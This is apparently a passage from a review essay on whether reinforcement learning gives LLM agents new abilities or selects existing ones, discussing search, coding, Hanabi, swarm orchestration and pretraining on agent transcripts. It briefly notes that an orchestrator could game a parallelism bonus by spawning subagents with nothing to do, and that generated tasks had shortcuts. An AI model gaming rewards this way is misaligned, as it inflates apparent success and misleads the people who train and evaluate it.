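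Adding the comparison questions gives ten gains and two losses. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. This is better evidence, but guessing could account for some of the changes, because many comparison questions have just two plausible answers and the imitation-trained model got 67 of the 100 right at least once without searching.

Training included no maths, and the maths test had no search tool, yet six maths problems were solved by only one of the two models, the same number as in each set of search questions. Results can therefore change this much even when training teaches nothing relevant. A limit of 64 attempts makes such changes likely, because a model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has about a 53% chance of failing all 64.

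The count also depends on when training stopped. After 850 updates, the model solved 78 of the two-hop questions, one more than the starting model, and after another 150 it solved 81. A variant trained with a small bonus for finding unusual combinations of paragraphs also solved 78, gaining four questions that the starting model had missed and losing three that it had solved. A fault on the computing cluster ended that run early, so it isn't a fair comparison of the two rewards. Still, a difference of three or four questions is about what one would expect between two checkpoints or runs.

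On the two-hop questions, average performance on a single attempt fell slightly after training, from 36.3% to 33.5%, and the trained model pulled ahead only when both models had several attempts. Zhai and colleagues take this as a sign of expansion, because Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern. But a model could produce the same pattern just by varying its attempts more. In 64 attempts at a question, the starting model produced about 40 different sequences of search queries on average, and the trained model about 45. Sampling the starting model at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more random, might therefore have closed some of the gap. Zhai and colleagues used one temperature throughout and list testing others among their most important next steps.

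They describe the mechanism as reweighting, in which training shifts probability towards the model's existing strategies that more often lead to a correct answer. This is close to the selection view. Both models stopped benefiting from extra searches after about two, so the trained one had not learned to follow longer chains. In all five two-hop questions that only the trained model solved, the starting model had found the paragraph with the linking name but then rephrased the first question, wrote too narrow a query, or picked out the wrong name. The trained model copied the right name into its second search.

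Zhai and colleagues tried to identify more precisely what had improved. They used the starting model to score the trained model's successful attempts, and its perplexity was 2.07 on the search queries and 3.08 on the reasoning. They infer that training mostly changed how the agent used what it had found. But reasoning may always be harder to predict than a short query, so the comparison also needs the starting model's perplexity on the queries and reasoning in its own attempts. In another test, they gave each model the search results from its own or the other's successful attempts and asked for an answer. Accuracy was between 13% and 15% in all four combinations, a difference of one or two questions.

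This can be both reweighting and expansion, because the individual steps were familiar to the starting model, but the trained model may have combined them to solve a few questions that the starting model had almost no chance of solving. The starting model was already a tuned assistant, so the experiment can't show whether the agent's methods go beyond what a model learns in pretraining.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning on the same questions

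The evidence that reinforcement learning worked better than imitation is clearer. The model solved nine of the two-hop questions only after reinforcement learning and one only after imitation. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The evidence that imitation made the starting model worse is much weaker. After imitation, the model solved three questions it had failed before and failed seven it had solved before, a split that chance would produce about a third of the time.

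Zhai and colleagues attribute the nine-to-one split to how each model learned, because both trained on the same questions. But the training differed in other ways too. Imitation used 200 worked solutions and took 12 minutes, while reinforcement learning used 16,000 of the model's own attempts and took about 55 hours. The worked solutions also followed fixed templates that searched for the exact titles of the right articles. After imitating them, the model produced only about 15 different query sequences in 64 attempts. This narrow range of queries could explain why extra attempts helped the imitation-trained model less, and more varied demonstrations might have prevented the narrowing.

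Imitation had the opposite result in the travel-planning experiments by Wu and colleagues. Imitating a stronger model's successes took a 3-billion-parameter model from no successes in 1,000 test cases to 12.2%, which gave reinforcement learning some successes to reinforce. Yue and colleagues also found that a small model could solve more maths problems after imitating a larger model's solutions. The benefit of imitation depends on whether the demonstrations contain something the model can't already do. The templates in the search experiment probably contained little that was new to the model, since it could already answer most of the questions.

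### An advantage that needs enough turns

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees which tests fail and revises it. BFCL requires a series of correct tool calls, and InterCode-SQL requires database queries. The main starting models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and the main training method was GRPO with a small KL penalty.

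The trained models continued to outperform the starting models on all four benchmarks as the number of attempts rose to 128. Zhu and colleagues report the same pattern with two other training algorithms, with models from two other families, and on Terminal-Bench, which tests realistic command-line tasks. These results give much broader support for expansion than the six changed search questions do, and they differ from the single-turn maths results, where the curves crossed.

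However, the sampling method favours the trained models. At each token, Zhu and colleagues let the model choose only from the most likely options that together make up 90% of the probability, a common method called top-p sampling. This can remove an uncommon action from the starting model's attempts entirely, so that no value of $k$ would reveal it. If training makes the action common enough, the trained model can still use it. The comparison would be fairer if both models could also use their less likely options. The limit of 128 attempts may also be too low to show the curves crossing, since some of the maths curves crossed only after more attempts than that.

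The advantage also depended on the number of turns allowed per attempt. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved within eight attempts, before and after GRPO training.

| Benchmark (full turn limit) | Quarter of the turns, before | Quarter of the turns, after | All the turns, before | All the turns, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
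| BFCL (24) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

With a quarter of the turns, training did not help on any benchmark and made the agent worse at programming. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but the agent also failed many of the possible ones, and any of the programming or database tasks can in principle be solved in a single turn. The larger model showed the same reversal on DeepCoder-MT, where training lowered its success rate from 42.8% to 31.5% with a quarter of the turns but raised it from 56.8% to 66.5% with all of them.

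This makes sense because a program that passed its tests on the tenth turn earned as much as one that passed on the first, so the reward did little to encourage a correct first submission. Zhu and colleagues then varied the turn limit at random during training and told the agent how many turns remained. After this training, the smaller model solved 38.1% of the programming tasks with a quarter of the turns, more than before any training. With all ten turns it solved 61.2%, slightly more than after the standard training.

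### Better recovery without better single steps

To find out what had improved, Zhu and colleagues gave both versions of the smaller model the same situations, half from each version's own attempts, and had each version propose 16 next actions. In FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, they scored each program by the share of tests it passed. The trained version's average action was better than the starting version's in only 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of programming situations.

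The result was different after a mistake. The researchers created errors in FrozenLake by making a random move that took the agent further from its goal. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model alter a program so that it passed fewer tests. From these situations, the trained model chose the better action in 65.7% of FrozenLake cases and 67.3% of programming cases. It also went on to complete more of the tasks:

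| Benchmark | Starting model completes the task after an error | Trained model completes the task after an error |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 22.9% | 38.5% |

The completion rates alone don't show that the trained model recovers better, because it also completes more tasks without the artificial errors. The scores for single actions are stronger evidence, since the trained model scores higher only after errors and late in an attempt. Zhu and colleagues call their artificial errors proxies, but they also collected 191 tool-call errors that the models made themselves on BFCL. When shown each error in context, the trained model corrected it on the next turn in 41.4% of cases, compared with 27.2% for the starting model.

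Reinforcement learning in multi-step environments may do more than select among behaviours the starting model already has, partly because it constantly exposes the model to its own mistakes and rewards it for recovering. Imitation gives it little practice at this. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for complete attempts rose by 0.331, while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097. Evaluating only isolated steps would therefore have suggested that the agent was getting worse.

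The recoveries were ordinary, however. In one example, the trained model removed an argument that a tool didn't accept, a common fix among command-line users, while the starting model repeated the error. The starting model also made such corrections in about a quarter of cases, so here too training made a familiar behaviour more frequent.

Some kinds of failure during training don't help. Wu and colleagues made the travel agent's tools fail at random while it trained. Failures in up to 5% of calls made little difference to its later success, but failures in 10% clearly reduced it. They tested the agent with working tools, so the experiment doesn't measure how well it had learned to cope with tool failures.

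### What a likelihood ratio can show

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the trained model combines ordinary actions into attempts that the starting model would almost never produce. Their evidence is the probability each model assigns to the other's work on Terminal-Bench. They first measured each action's negative log-likelihood under the starting model (higher means less probable). The average was 10.25 for the starting model's own actions and 12.20 for the trained model's.

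The paper describes these as values per token, but its formula adds up all the tokens in an action. The numbers also make sense only as totals in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. At 12.2 nats per token, the starting model would give a typical token a probability of about five in a million. As totals, the figures mean the starting model gives a typical action by the trained model about one-seventh the probability it gives one of its own, a modest difference for a whole command.

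The second measure covers a complete attempt. If $r_t$ is everything the model writes on turn $t$, including its reasoning, and $h_t$ is everything that came before, the cumulative log-likelihood ratio is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(\tau) = \sum_t \left[\log \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(r_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_0(r_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the trained model and $\pi_0$ the starting model. It reached about 228 for the trained model's successful attempts and 26 for the starting model's. A ratio of 228 nats means that the trained model gives the recorded text about $10^{99}$ times the probability that the starting model does.

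This sounds as if the starting model could never have succeeded, but the ratio applies to one exact text, not to the strategy behind it. For attempts at a single task, sampled from the trained model without any cuts, the average ratio over its successes splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{LLR} \mid S\right] = \log\frac{P_{\mathrm{RL}}(S)}{P_0(S)} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(\cdot \mid S) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid S)\big)$$

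Here $S$ means that the attempt succeeds. The first part compares the two models' chances of success, which is what the dispute is about. The second compares their successful attempts, including every difference in wording, formatting and length. If training raised a model's success rate from 1% to 50%, the first part would be only 3.9 nats, and the remaining 224 would come from differences in how the two models succeed. A rise of about 1% in the probability of each token would add up to roughly that much over an attempt of 20,000 tokens.

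The figure of 26 for the starting model's successes is strange for a related reason. With unrestricted sampling, the average ratio over those successes can't exceed the logarithm of $P_{\mathrm{RL}}(S)/P_0(S)$. An average of 26 would therefore require the trained model to succeed about 200 billion times as often as the starting model, which is impossible on tasks that the starting model solved in a practical test. The likely explanation is that the sampling settings favoured each model's most probable tokens. If training made the model more confident in general, the trained model would give higher probability to such text, whichever model wrote it. This effect may also account for part of the 228.

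Length doesn't explain the gap between the two figures. When Zhu and colleagues paired attempts of similar length at the same task, the difference was still 185.9 nats on Terminal-Bench and 805.8 nats on BFCL. Yet on BFCL, the share of tasks solved within eight attempts rose by only about 4 percentage points for the smaller model and 7 for the larger. So a very large shift in probability can come with a small gain in capability. The likelihood analysis shows that training changed what the model writes over a long attempt, while each action on its own stayed fairly ordinary. It can't show that the starting model was unable to solve the tasks.

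### Moving to a different interface

An agent may do better in its training environment because it has learned the task or because it has learned that environment's interface. *Playing with Fire* (2026) tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The paper used three versions of the interface, or scaffold, which differed in how much information they gave the model and how much it had to work out.

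A 4-billion-parameter model improved a great deal on the scaffolds it trained with, but the gains did not carry over to a new one that required basic knowledge of the game. Further training on one scaffold could even make it worse on another it had already practised. A 120-billion-parameter model, which played better before this training, improved on all the scaffolds held out from it. The study concludes that transfer depends on how competent a model is before reinforcement learning. With only two models, which also differ greatly in size, it's hard to separate the effect of prior knowledge of the game from that of general ability.

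A pass@k curve on the training scaffold would have overstated what the small model had learned. The model might solve hands there that its starting model never solved, then lose that advantage when the same hands appeared in another format. Zhai and colleagues tested their agent with the same tool it had trained on, so their search results don't show whether its gains depend on that tool.

Some of the small model's training did have wider effects. The researchers built 10,000 exercises in working out what each player could know, which the starting model almost never solved. Training on these raised the share of unrelated logic problems the model solved within eight attempts from 15% to 37%, and further training on Hanabi raised it to 61%. The game-tracking skill still didn't transfer directly to a new scaffold. But when trained on two Hanabi tasks at once, a model that had already done the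 exercises took about half as many steps to reach the starting model's level. Reinforcement learning on one task can therefore make later learning easier even when the skill doesn't carry over, and comparing which problems are solvable at a single point in training wouldn't reveal this.

### Larger models and software tasks

The largest model in this literature is Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained it on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks without a KL penalty. Their employer, Surge AI, supplies training data and built the tasks, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the tasks are effective. On Terminal-Bench 4, a harder successor to the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues used, the model solved none of the 66 tasks before training and five after. On SWE-Marathon,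 which requires building complete software systems, it solved one of 20 tasks before training and five after.

Each model had only one attempt per task, so the rise from zero to five may not reflect new capability. If the starting model had a 3% chance on every task, it would still fail all 66 about 13% of the time. Its failures on another benchmark, DeepSWE, suggest that it was often close. Half of its failed attempts there passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and passed 121 of 137 tests. A few more attempts might well have corrected a mistake like that.

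Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts at tasks that only the trained model had solved. The trained model kept track of all the requirements, tested cases its own code might not handle, and protected features that already worked. When a task asked for a decompression program in an environment with no reference version, it first wrote a compressor to generate test data. They conclude that the model learned a way of finishing work rather than new knowledge of programming. Because they chose the pairs from its successes, the examples don't show how often it worked this way, but they do show that a model can solve new tasks using methods familiar to people.

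The model improved on the two benchmarks that used an agent interface absent from training. This agrees with the result for the larger Hanabi model. After training, the model also needed fewer steps, and its median on DeepSWE fell from 150 to 98. By contrast, the small agents that Zhu and colleagues trained showed an advantage only when they had many turns, so that dependence may come from their models or rewards rather than from multi-step training in general.

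Published results for other large software agents also tend to give the success rate on a single attempt. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter agent fixed 61.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified after imitation and reinforcement learning. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports a rise from about 32% to 42% on a multilingual version of the benchmark. Before training, its developers removed tasks that were too hard for the starting model, a common practice that concentrated training on problems the model could already sometimes solve.

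The software study by Golubev and colleagues went further by reporting results over ten attempts. The trained model kept a clear lead, but ten attempts are too few to show whether the starting model would have caught up with more.

The available evidence on computer use is closer to the selection view. *CaptchaArena* (2026) trained an agent on interactive puzzles like those websites use to block automated programs. After imitation training, reinforcement learning added 1.2 percentage points with one attempt and 0.8 with five, so its small advantage shrank with more attempts. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) also found limited gains after strong imitation training, which it attributes to a well-trained model making fewer errors for reinforcement learning to correct. That study covers a single step, finding the right place to click. Neither result shows what longer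 training on long computer tasks would do.

### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive test would start with a model trained only to predict text, on a documented dataset that researchers could search for recorded agent sessions. The model may not know how to call a tool, so its prompt would need a few examples of the format. Otherwise, researchers would mistake ignorance of the format for an inability to solve the task. The model would have the same tools, instructions and turn limits before and after reinforcement learning. Lin and Xu's experiment lacked this control.

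The starting model and the trained model would each need thousands of attempts per task. If the starting model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. For 100 tasks, that comes to 300,000 attempts for each model. A system running 280 attempts at once, the scale of one open training project, would need up to 22 days per model if each attempt took half an hour. The researchers would also have to sample without discarding unlikely tokens and try several temperatures for each model, so that they didn't mistake a difference in the variety of outputs for a difference in ability.

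The training run should be long, because a model can appear to make no progress for hundreds of steps and then improve suddenly, as happened on the puzzles of Sun and colleagues. The trillion-parameter model received only 216 updates. Several copies of the starting model should be trained with different random seeds, and a task should count as gained only if most of the copies can solve it. Testing the starting model twice would show how many tasks are solved in one test but not the other by chance.

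If the starting model eventually solved the same tasks, the selection view would be right about which problems are solvable, even if training had made success thousands of times more frequent. If several trained copies reliably solved tasks that the starting model had failed thousands of times, reinforcement learning would, for practical purposes, have expanded what the model could do. Researchers would then have to read the successful attempts to find out whether the copies had found a new strategy or had become reliable enough to complete a long series of familiar steps.

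## Which rewarded behaviours are rare in training text

To find out whether a trained model works in ways that people have written about, researchers need to trace where particular rewarded behaviours came from, not just compare how many tasks it and another model can solve. It helps to know whether human writing contains a precedent for a behaviour, whether the starting model can already produce it when prompted, and whether it becomes more frequent during reinforcement learning.

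If all three answers are yes, training has probably selected a behaviour the model already had. If a behaviour has no human precedent, no prompt brings it out, and it appears only during training, then the selection view is wrong about that behaviour. Mixed results are harder to interpret, because a prompt can fail if it is badly worded, and a starting model that does what the prompt asks may have learned the behaviour from another model's transcripts.

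*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes four behaviours that suit these tests. Moonshot wrote the report to explain how it built a strong model, not to trace the origins of the model's habits, so several results are missing:

| Rewarded behaviour | Human precedent | Starting model when prompted | Change during reinforcement learning |
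|---|---|---|---|
| Directing parallel copies of itself | Delegation and parallel programming, though rarely with copies of oneself | Not reported | Became steadily more common |
| Keeping its reasoning short | Timed exams and concise proofs | Not reported | Output 25 to 30% shorter |
| Measuring images by writing code | Image-analysis programs | Yes, after fine-tuning on text alone | Test scores rose, but frequency not reported |
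| Operating a screen by coordinates | Almost everyone uses a mouse, but few people write down the coordinates | Not reported | Not reported |

### Directing copies of itself

In a mode called Agent Swarm, Kimi K2.5 acts as an orchestrator that divides a task among other running models, called subagents. It has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and instructions the orchestrator writes, and another that sends the subagent a task. The subagent then searches, browses or runs code on its own and returns a single message. Kimi's announcement of the model gives a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6. K2.5 is the only industrial system in that survey whose developers explicitly say they trained the orchestrator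 by reinforcement learning.

During training, the subagents were fixed checkpoints from earlier in the model's development, small ones at first and larger ones later. Moonshot updated only the orchestrator and treated the subagents' messages as observations, much like error messages in a coding environment. Training the orchestrator and subagents together would have made it hard to assign credit, because a correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent did its part well.

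The reward had three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term is a bonus for creating subagents, which Moonshot added because orchestrators tended to settle into doing all the work themselves. An orchestrator can collect that bonus by creating subagents with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The last term scores the final result. Moonshot gradually reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so by the end of training only the final result affected the reward.

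Moonshot also limited the length of each attempt in an unusual way. It counted critical steps, which measure how long the work takes when parts of it run at the same time:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

Here $S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number taken by subagent $i$. Among the subagents in each stage, only the slowest one's steps count. Suppose a task requires five searches on each of 20 companies. An agent working alone needs 100 critical steps. An orchestrator that launches 20 subagents in one step needs only six, even though the swarm also makes 100 searches, so only the swarm can finish within a limit of 50 critical steps.

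Moonshot chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as broad searches and bulk downloads. The tasks did not include instructions to work in parallel, but the model may still have had a hint during training, because in Moonshot's tests the description of the tool for assigning tasks encourages the model to launch several agents at once "to maximize performance".

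As training went on, the orchestrator ran more subagents in parallel and its accuracy rose. According to Kimi, the step limit was there to "force parallel strategies to emerge". The environment rewarded something that a model would not do by default. But the orchestrator must have created subagents at least occasionally before the bonus had any effect.

The published scores compare the swarm with a single agent:

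| Benchmark | Single agent | Single agent that clears its history | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | Not reported | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6% | Not reported | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the single agent took between 3 and 4.5 times as long as the swarm to reach the same score. The gap widened as the target score rose, because a single agent has to make its extra searches one after another.

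All of these scores come from the same trained model, so they show the benefit of working as a swarm but not how much reinforcement learning contributed. To measure reinforcement learning's contribution, Moonshot would have to test the checkpoint from before swarm training with the same two tools and a prompt telling it to divide up the work. If that checkpoint scored nearly as well as the trained model, training would mainly have taught the model to delegate without being told.

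### Clearing the context

Another problem that agents have and human authors don't is running out of space for text. Kimi K2.5 can take in 256,000 tokens at once, and a long search can fill this space with web pages before the agent finds an answer. In the first column of the table, an attempt that overran the limit counted as a failure. In the middle column, software deleted the agent's whole history when the history passed a set length, and the agent carried on.

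That deletion rule raised the BrowseComp score by 14.3 points, and the swarm scored only 3.5 points higher than that. Most of the swarm's advantage over a plain single agent may therefore come from having more context space. Each subagent reads web pages in its own context and returns only a short message, so the orchestrator's context fills slowly. But the swarm also reached its score in far fewer critical steps, which the deletion rule can't match.

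The deletion rule is not a learned behaviour, because the model does not control when its history is deleted. Delegation is learned, and it keeps the orchestrator's context small, although the reward did not depend on context size. Training rewarded the orchestrator for using subagents, finishing subtasks and getting good results within a limited number of steps. The orchestrator thus learned to manage its memory as a side effect of training for speed and accuracy.

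### Precedents for a swarm

Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour extremely unlike that of any real person or fictional character would be evidence against the persona account. They add that individual cases are often hard to judge, and directing a swarm is one such case.

Much of this is familiar from human work and fiction. Managers divide up work, and programmers write code that runs many copies of a process at once. Critical steps are named after the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that determines how long a job takes. Kimi's examples of subagent roles, such as "Physics Researcher" and "Fact Checker", could be job titles. In David Brin's novel *Kiln People*, people send out short-lived clay duplicates of themselves to run errands.

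The circumstances in which an orchestrator delegates are less familiar than delegation itself. An orchestrator can start a subagent by writing a sentence and stop it a minute later. The subagent is as capable as its model allows, starts with no information about the task except the orchestrator's description, and is likely to make the same mistakes as other subagents. A human manager learns from experience how many people to assign to a job, but that experience includes salaries, training and meetings. Reinforcement learning trains the orchestrator when to delegate and how finely to divide a task under quite different constraints. If training has produced strategies that people don't describe, they are more likely to involve those choices than delegation itself.

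Researchers can't detect such strategies from average parallelism. A swarm of 20 subagents could take one company each, a division of work any manager might think of, or all answer the same question so that the orchestrator can take a vote. Researchers would have to sort the orchestrator's plans by how they divide the work and see which kinds became more common during training.

### Keeping reasoning short

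A model that reasons at length before answering costs more to run, so Moonshot trains its models to use fewer tokens. Its method, Toggle, alternates between two kinds of reward. For some updates, the model earns the usual reward for a correct answer. For others, the reward becomes

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\bar r(x) < c \ \text{ or } \ |y| \le \text{budget}(x)\}$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the model's average success on problem $x$, $c$ is a threshold, $|y|$ is the length of the answer, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if either condition holds and 0 otherwise. Moonshot sets each problem's budget at the start of training from the lengths of the model's own correct answers. Suppose the budget is 10,000 tokens. A correct answer of 12,000 tokens earns nothing if the model usually solves the problem, but earns full reward if the problem is still hard for it.

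Toggle alternates because models trained under a rigid limit tend to cut their reasoning short even when they have more tokens available. When Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, output became 25 to 30% shorter on average, with almost no loss of accuracy. The model repeated its checks less often and did fewer mechanical calculations. When Moonshot trained it only on maths and programming, its answers to science and general-knowledge questions also became shorter.

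This is the best before-and-after evidence among the four cases because it compares the same model with and without the training. But it doesn't show that the training moved the model away from human text. Published mathematics seldom includes repeated checking, so a model that drops it may be writing more like a human author. Prompting the model to reason briefly might have had a similar effect, though it could also have reduced accuracy on hard problems. The token limit, which was calculated from the model's own past answers, is more unusual than the behaviour it produced.

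### Measuring images and clicking on screens

Moonshot found that models pretrained on text and images don't naturally use tools to examine images. Developers usually fix this with written demonstrations, most of which cover simple operations such as cropping or rotating. Moonshot fine-tuned its model on text alone, including examples of Python programming, and the model began to analyse images by writing code. For example, it estimated an object's size by turning every pixel black or white and counting the pixels of one colour.

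Scientists have long counted cells in this way, and instructions are easy to find online. The model presumably combined what it had learned about image-processing code and about pictures. In preliminary experiments, adding demonstrations that used images made the results much worse, possibly because good examples were scarce. The model therefore did not need human examples of the exact behaviour. This fits the selection view well, since a small amount of indirect fine-tuning brought out a method whose parts the model had already learned.

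Reinforcement learning on visual tasks then raised the model's scores on four image benchmarks. One reason is that the fine-tuned model had sometimes ignored the image, and this training rewarded only answers that required looking at it. The scores don't show whether the model used pixel-counting code more often afterwards or found other methods.

Operating a computer requires the related skill of naming a position on a screenshot. At each step of Moonshot's tests, the model receives the task, its earlier thoughts and the last three screenshots, then writes a line of code that moves the mouse or types. People seldom record where on the screen they click. The main written examples are scripts for automating or testing software.

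Moonshot filled this gap in pretraining by including screenshots and sequences of actions from desktop computers, phones and websites, some of them demonstrations by human annotators. In reinforcement learning, some tasks rewarded the model for pointing accurately, with a score that fell smoothly with distance from the target. With a Gaussian curve whose standard deviation is 20 pixels (an invented figure), a guess 10 pixels away would score 0.88 and one 60 pixels away about 0.01. This partial credit lets a model improve before it can hit a small button.

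The finished model completed 63.3% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, using only mouse and keyboard actions. Without a score from before reinforcement learning, we cannot tell how much of this came from the demonstrations. They may account for most of it, since two studies of computer use discussed earlier found that reinforcement learning added little after strong imitation training. If so, developers made up for the rarity of screen operation in text mainly by recording something people commonly do.

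### How rare is too rare to learn

A model may have learned a behaviour from text even if the behaviour is rare there. Suppose it appears in one web page out of 100,000. A researcher who samples 200,000 pages should expect to find two examples and has about a 14% chance of finding none. Pretraining data of ten billion pages would contain about 100,000 examples.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report by the Russian technology company Yandex on a model it trained from scratch, describes a search of about 140 billion web documents for competition-level maths problems with a definite answer. After filtering, Yandex kept a million problems, or roughly one per 140,000 documents. The problems were already on the web, but they were scattered, and Yandex wanted them in one place.

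The same report gives a reason not to assume that a model learns whatever its training data include. Yandex added many documents chosen for their factual content, which helped in short training runs. In longer runs on a much larger mixture, factual scores did not rise as expected and were sometimes lower than before. The team attributes this to each useful fact having become a smaller share of the mixture. Training on the data more times did not solve the problem, but rewriting the facts in varied forms helped. If habits of work behave like facts in this respect, a strategy could appear thousands of times in pretraining data and still have little effect on the model.

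A direct count of agent-like behaviour would therefore be useful but not decisive. It would have to find sequences where someone acts, sees the result and changes their next step because of it. The count of 200,000 mathematical web documents described earlier covers two habits of reasoning but not tool use. A new count would best use pages published before language-model agents existed, since later pages may include agents' output.

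Yandex counted backtracking, checking and subgoal-setting in written reasoning, and found that the process was expensive and that the counts mostly tracked the length of the text. A study that found few of these patterns on the web might therefore only reflect the shortness of web pages. It would need to compare documents of similar length, then test whether a model pretrained on them behaves as the counts predict.

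### How agent transcripts enter pretraining

The main objection to all these examples is that agent behaviour is no longer rare in training text, because developers add it. Moonshot added recorded screen actions. Yandex went further and trained what it released as a base model on transcripts of tool use.

Yandex first trained its model on 17.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on 290 billion tokens of longer documents. A final stage of 280 billion tokens contained worked reasoning and agent transcripts. The transcripts came from several sources, and people originally supplied more of the behaviour in some than in others.

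Yandex made some of the transcripts by converting ordinary text that describes a procedure in several steps into tool use. A hypothetical web page might explain how to move a hotel booking to another date. Its transcript would contain a call that looks up the booking, the returned record, a call that checks which rooms are free, and a call that changes the date. Software would supply the calls and their results for a procedure that a person devised.

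Other transcripts record a language model working in artificial environments, similar to the 1,000 machine-written scenarios described earlier. Yandex measured the difficulty of the tasks by giving them to GLM-5.2, another developer's model. It solved 58.1% of the easy tasks within four attempts, taking about 13 steps on average, and 32.1% of the hard ones, taking about 27 steps. Covering more subject areas improved results more than adding similar tasks in the same areas. With four transcripts per task, this source yielded 7 billion tokens.

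Yandex generated search questions with software that started with a web page and wrote a question whose answer was a name. The software then looked up that name, found a related one in a new document, and repeated this up to ten times. A final question required the agent to follow the whole chain in reverse, with at least eight searches. Two large open models answered only 39% and 43% of these questions. Yandex prepared 10,000 questions and about a billion tokens of transcripts from attempts at them.

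Yandex also pretrained this model on attempts saved from its own reinforcement learning runs. It combined software-repair sessions with examples of repairs that involve no interaction with a computer, as *daVinci-Dev* did.

The environment and search transcripts total about 8 billion tokens. If training used each transcript once, they made up roughly 3% of the final stage and less than 0.05% of all the training text. The other sources add to this, but agent behaviour was probably still a small part of the training text.

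### What the transcripts change

Yandex tested whether training on difficult reasoning problems alone would prepare a model for agent tasks. It took one of its own checkpoints, which had trained on reasoning without tool use, and a comparable base model from Alibaba's Qwen series, and fine-tuned both on the same agent data. Yandex's checkpoint did substantially worse than the Qwen model on most agent benchmarks. After Yandex added converted text and artificial environments to pretraining, its model closed much of the gap and matched or beat Qwen on some tasks.

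In a second comparison, Yandex pretrained models with and without agent data, gave them the same fine-tuning, and then trained them by reinforcement learning. The model pretrained with agent data learned more stably and ended at a higher level. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* gives no figures for either comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. The result agrees with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning works best on behaviour that already appeared in a model's training data.

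Yandex reports the gains from some individual data sources. The search transcripts added about 3 percentage points on a web research benchmark. The software data added 7 points on an internal test of software skills and 3 points on a test of complete repairs.

The largest gains in the report come from the whole final stage. With the same fine-tuning afterwards, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.0% before that stage to 54.2% after it. On VitaBench, which tests agents that serve customers, the share of tasks solved rose by 7.9 points with one attempt and by 15.5 points with four. But the stage also included a lot of mathematical and programming reasoning, so these gains can't all be due to agent transcripts.

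Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 2,852 command-line sessions. Its results improved on all 12 benchmarks they used, including by 14.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 11.3% on VitaBench. With so few examples, the model probably learned to organise skills it already had. This was supervised fine-tuning on an already capable model, so it doesn't show what the same sessions would do in pretraining.

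The sessions were unusual mainly for their length. Zou and colleagues had the same model attempt tasks sampled from nine other public collections. Those sessions averaged between 4 and 16 turns, depending on the collection, compared with 53 in the team's own. Long transcripts may therefore be scarce even where agent transcripts are plentiful.

Producing long sessions took some effort because hard tasks often had shortcuts. In the method of Zou and colleagues, one agent researches a real professional problem and another builds a task from it. A third agent, which knows only what the eventual student will know, then tries the task. If its session shows that the builder left too little to do, the task goes back for repair. For example, a task meant to test whether an agent can write an important function might include files that already contain that function, with only one number left to change.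 Once a task works, the system adds requirements that depend on earlier results, so the agent has to return to its previous work.

### Precedents that people did not write

These transcripts give a model agent behaviour to imitate, but that behaviour is not human. In the work of Zou and colleagues, language models researched the problems, built the tasks and tested them, and another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, carried out every session that the student model learned from. Developers typically train such models by reinforcement learning before anyone uses them as teachers.

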